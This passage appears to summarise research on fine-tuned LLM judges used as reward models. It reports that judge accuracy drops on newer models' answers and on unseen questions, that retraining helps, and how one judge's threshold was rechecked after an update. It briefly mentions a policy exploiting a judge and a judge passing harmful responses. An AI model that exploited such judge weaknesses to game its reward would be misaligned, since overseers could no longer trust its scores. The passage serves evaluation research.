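Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested whether pairwise judges stay accurate on answers from newer models. They trained three judge models, each by three methods, on mathematics answers from older, weaker models. Each pair contained one right and one wrong answer from the same model. When the judges evaluated answers from newer, stronger models, accuracy fell in all nine cases, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points.

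Training the judges on the newer answers instead of the older ones raised their accuracy on the newer answers in all nine cases, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. Developers may not need to train new judges from scratch, since with one of the training methods, further training the old judges on new answers gave about half of the full benefit for one model and nearly all of it for the other two.

Judges were also less accurate on questions they had not seen in training in 17 of 18 comparisons, by as much as 10.2 points. A developer who updates a judge during a run can train it on the run's own prompts, but should then calibrate the threshold on comparisons the judge has not seen. The study measured accuracy, not calibration. It shows that judges go out of date, but because the newer models had not trained against these judges, it does not show that retraining can keep a judge accurate when a policy is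 exploiting it.

Updating the judge changes the reward, so the judge's threshold and confident errors need checking again. When Jev's developer released a new version, Lee and colleagues rescored 4,324 labelled items for $0.14. The old and new versions agreed on at least 98.2% of items in every dataset, and the new one still confidently passed 29 of the 267 harmful responses. Rerunning the original selection rule would have lowered the threshold from 93% to 86% because of one or two calibration items. They kept the old threshold, which still met its accuracy target, and repeated the training test with the new version.
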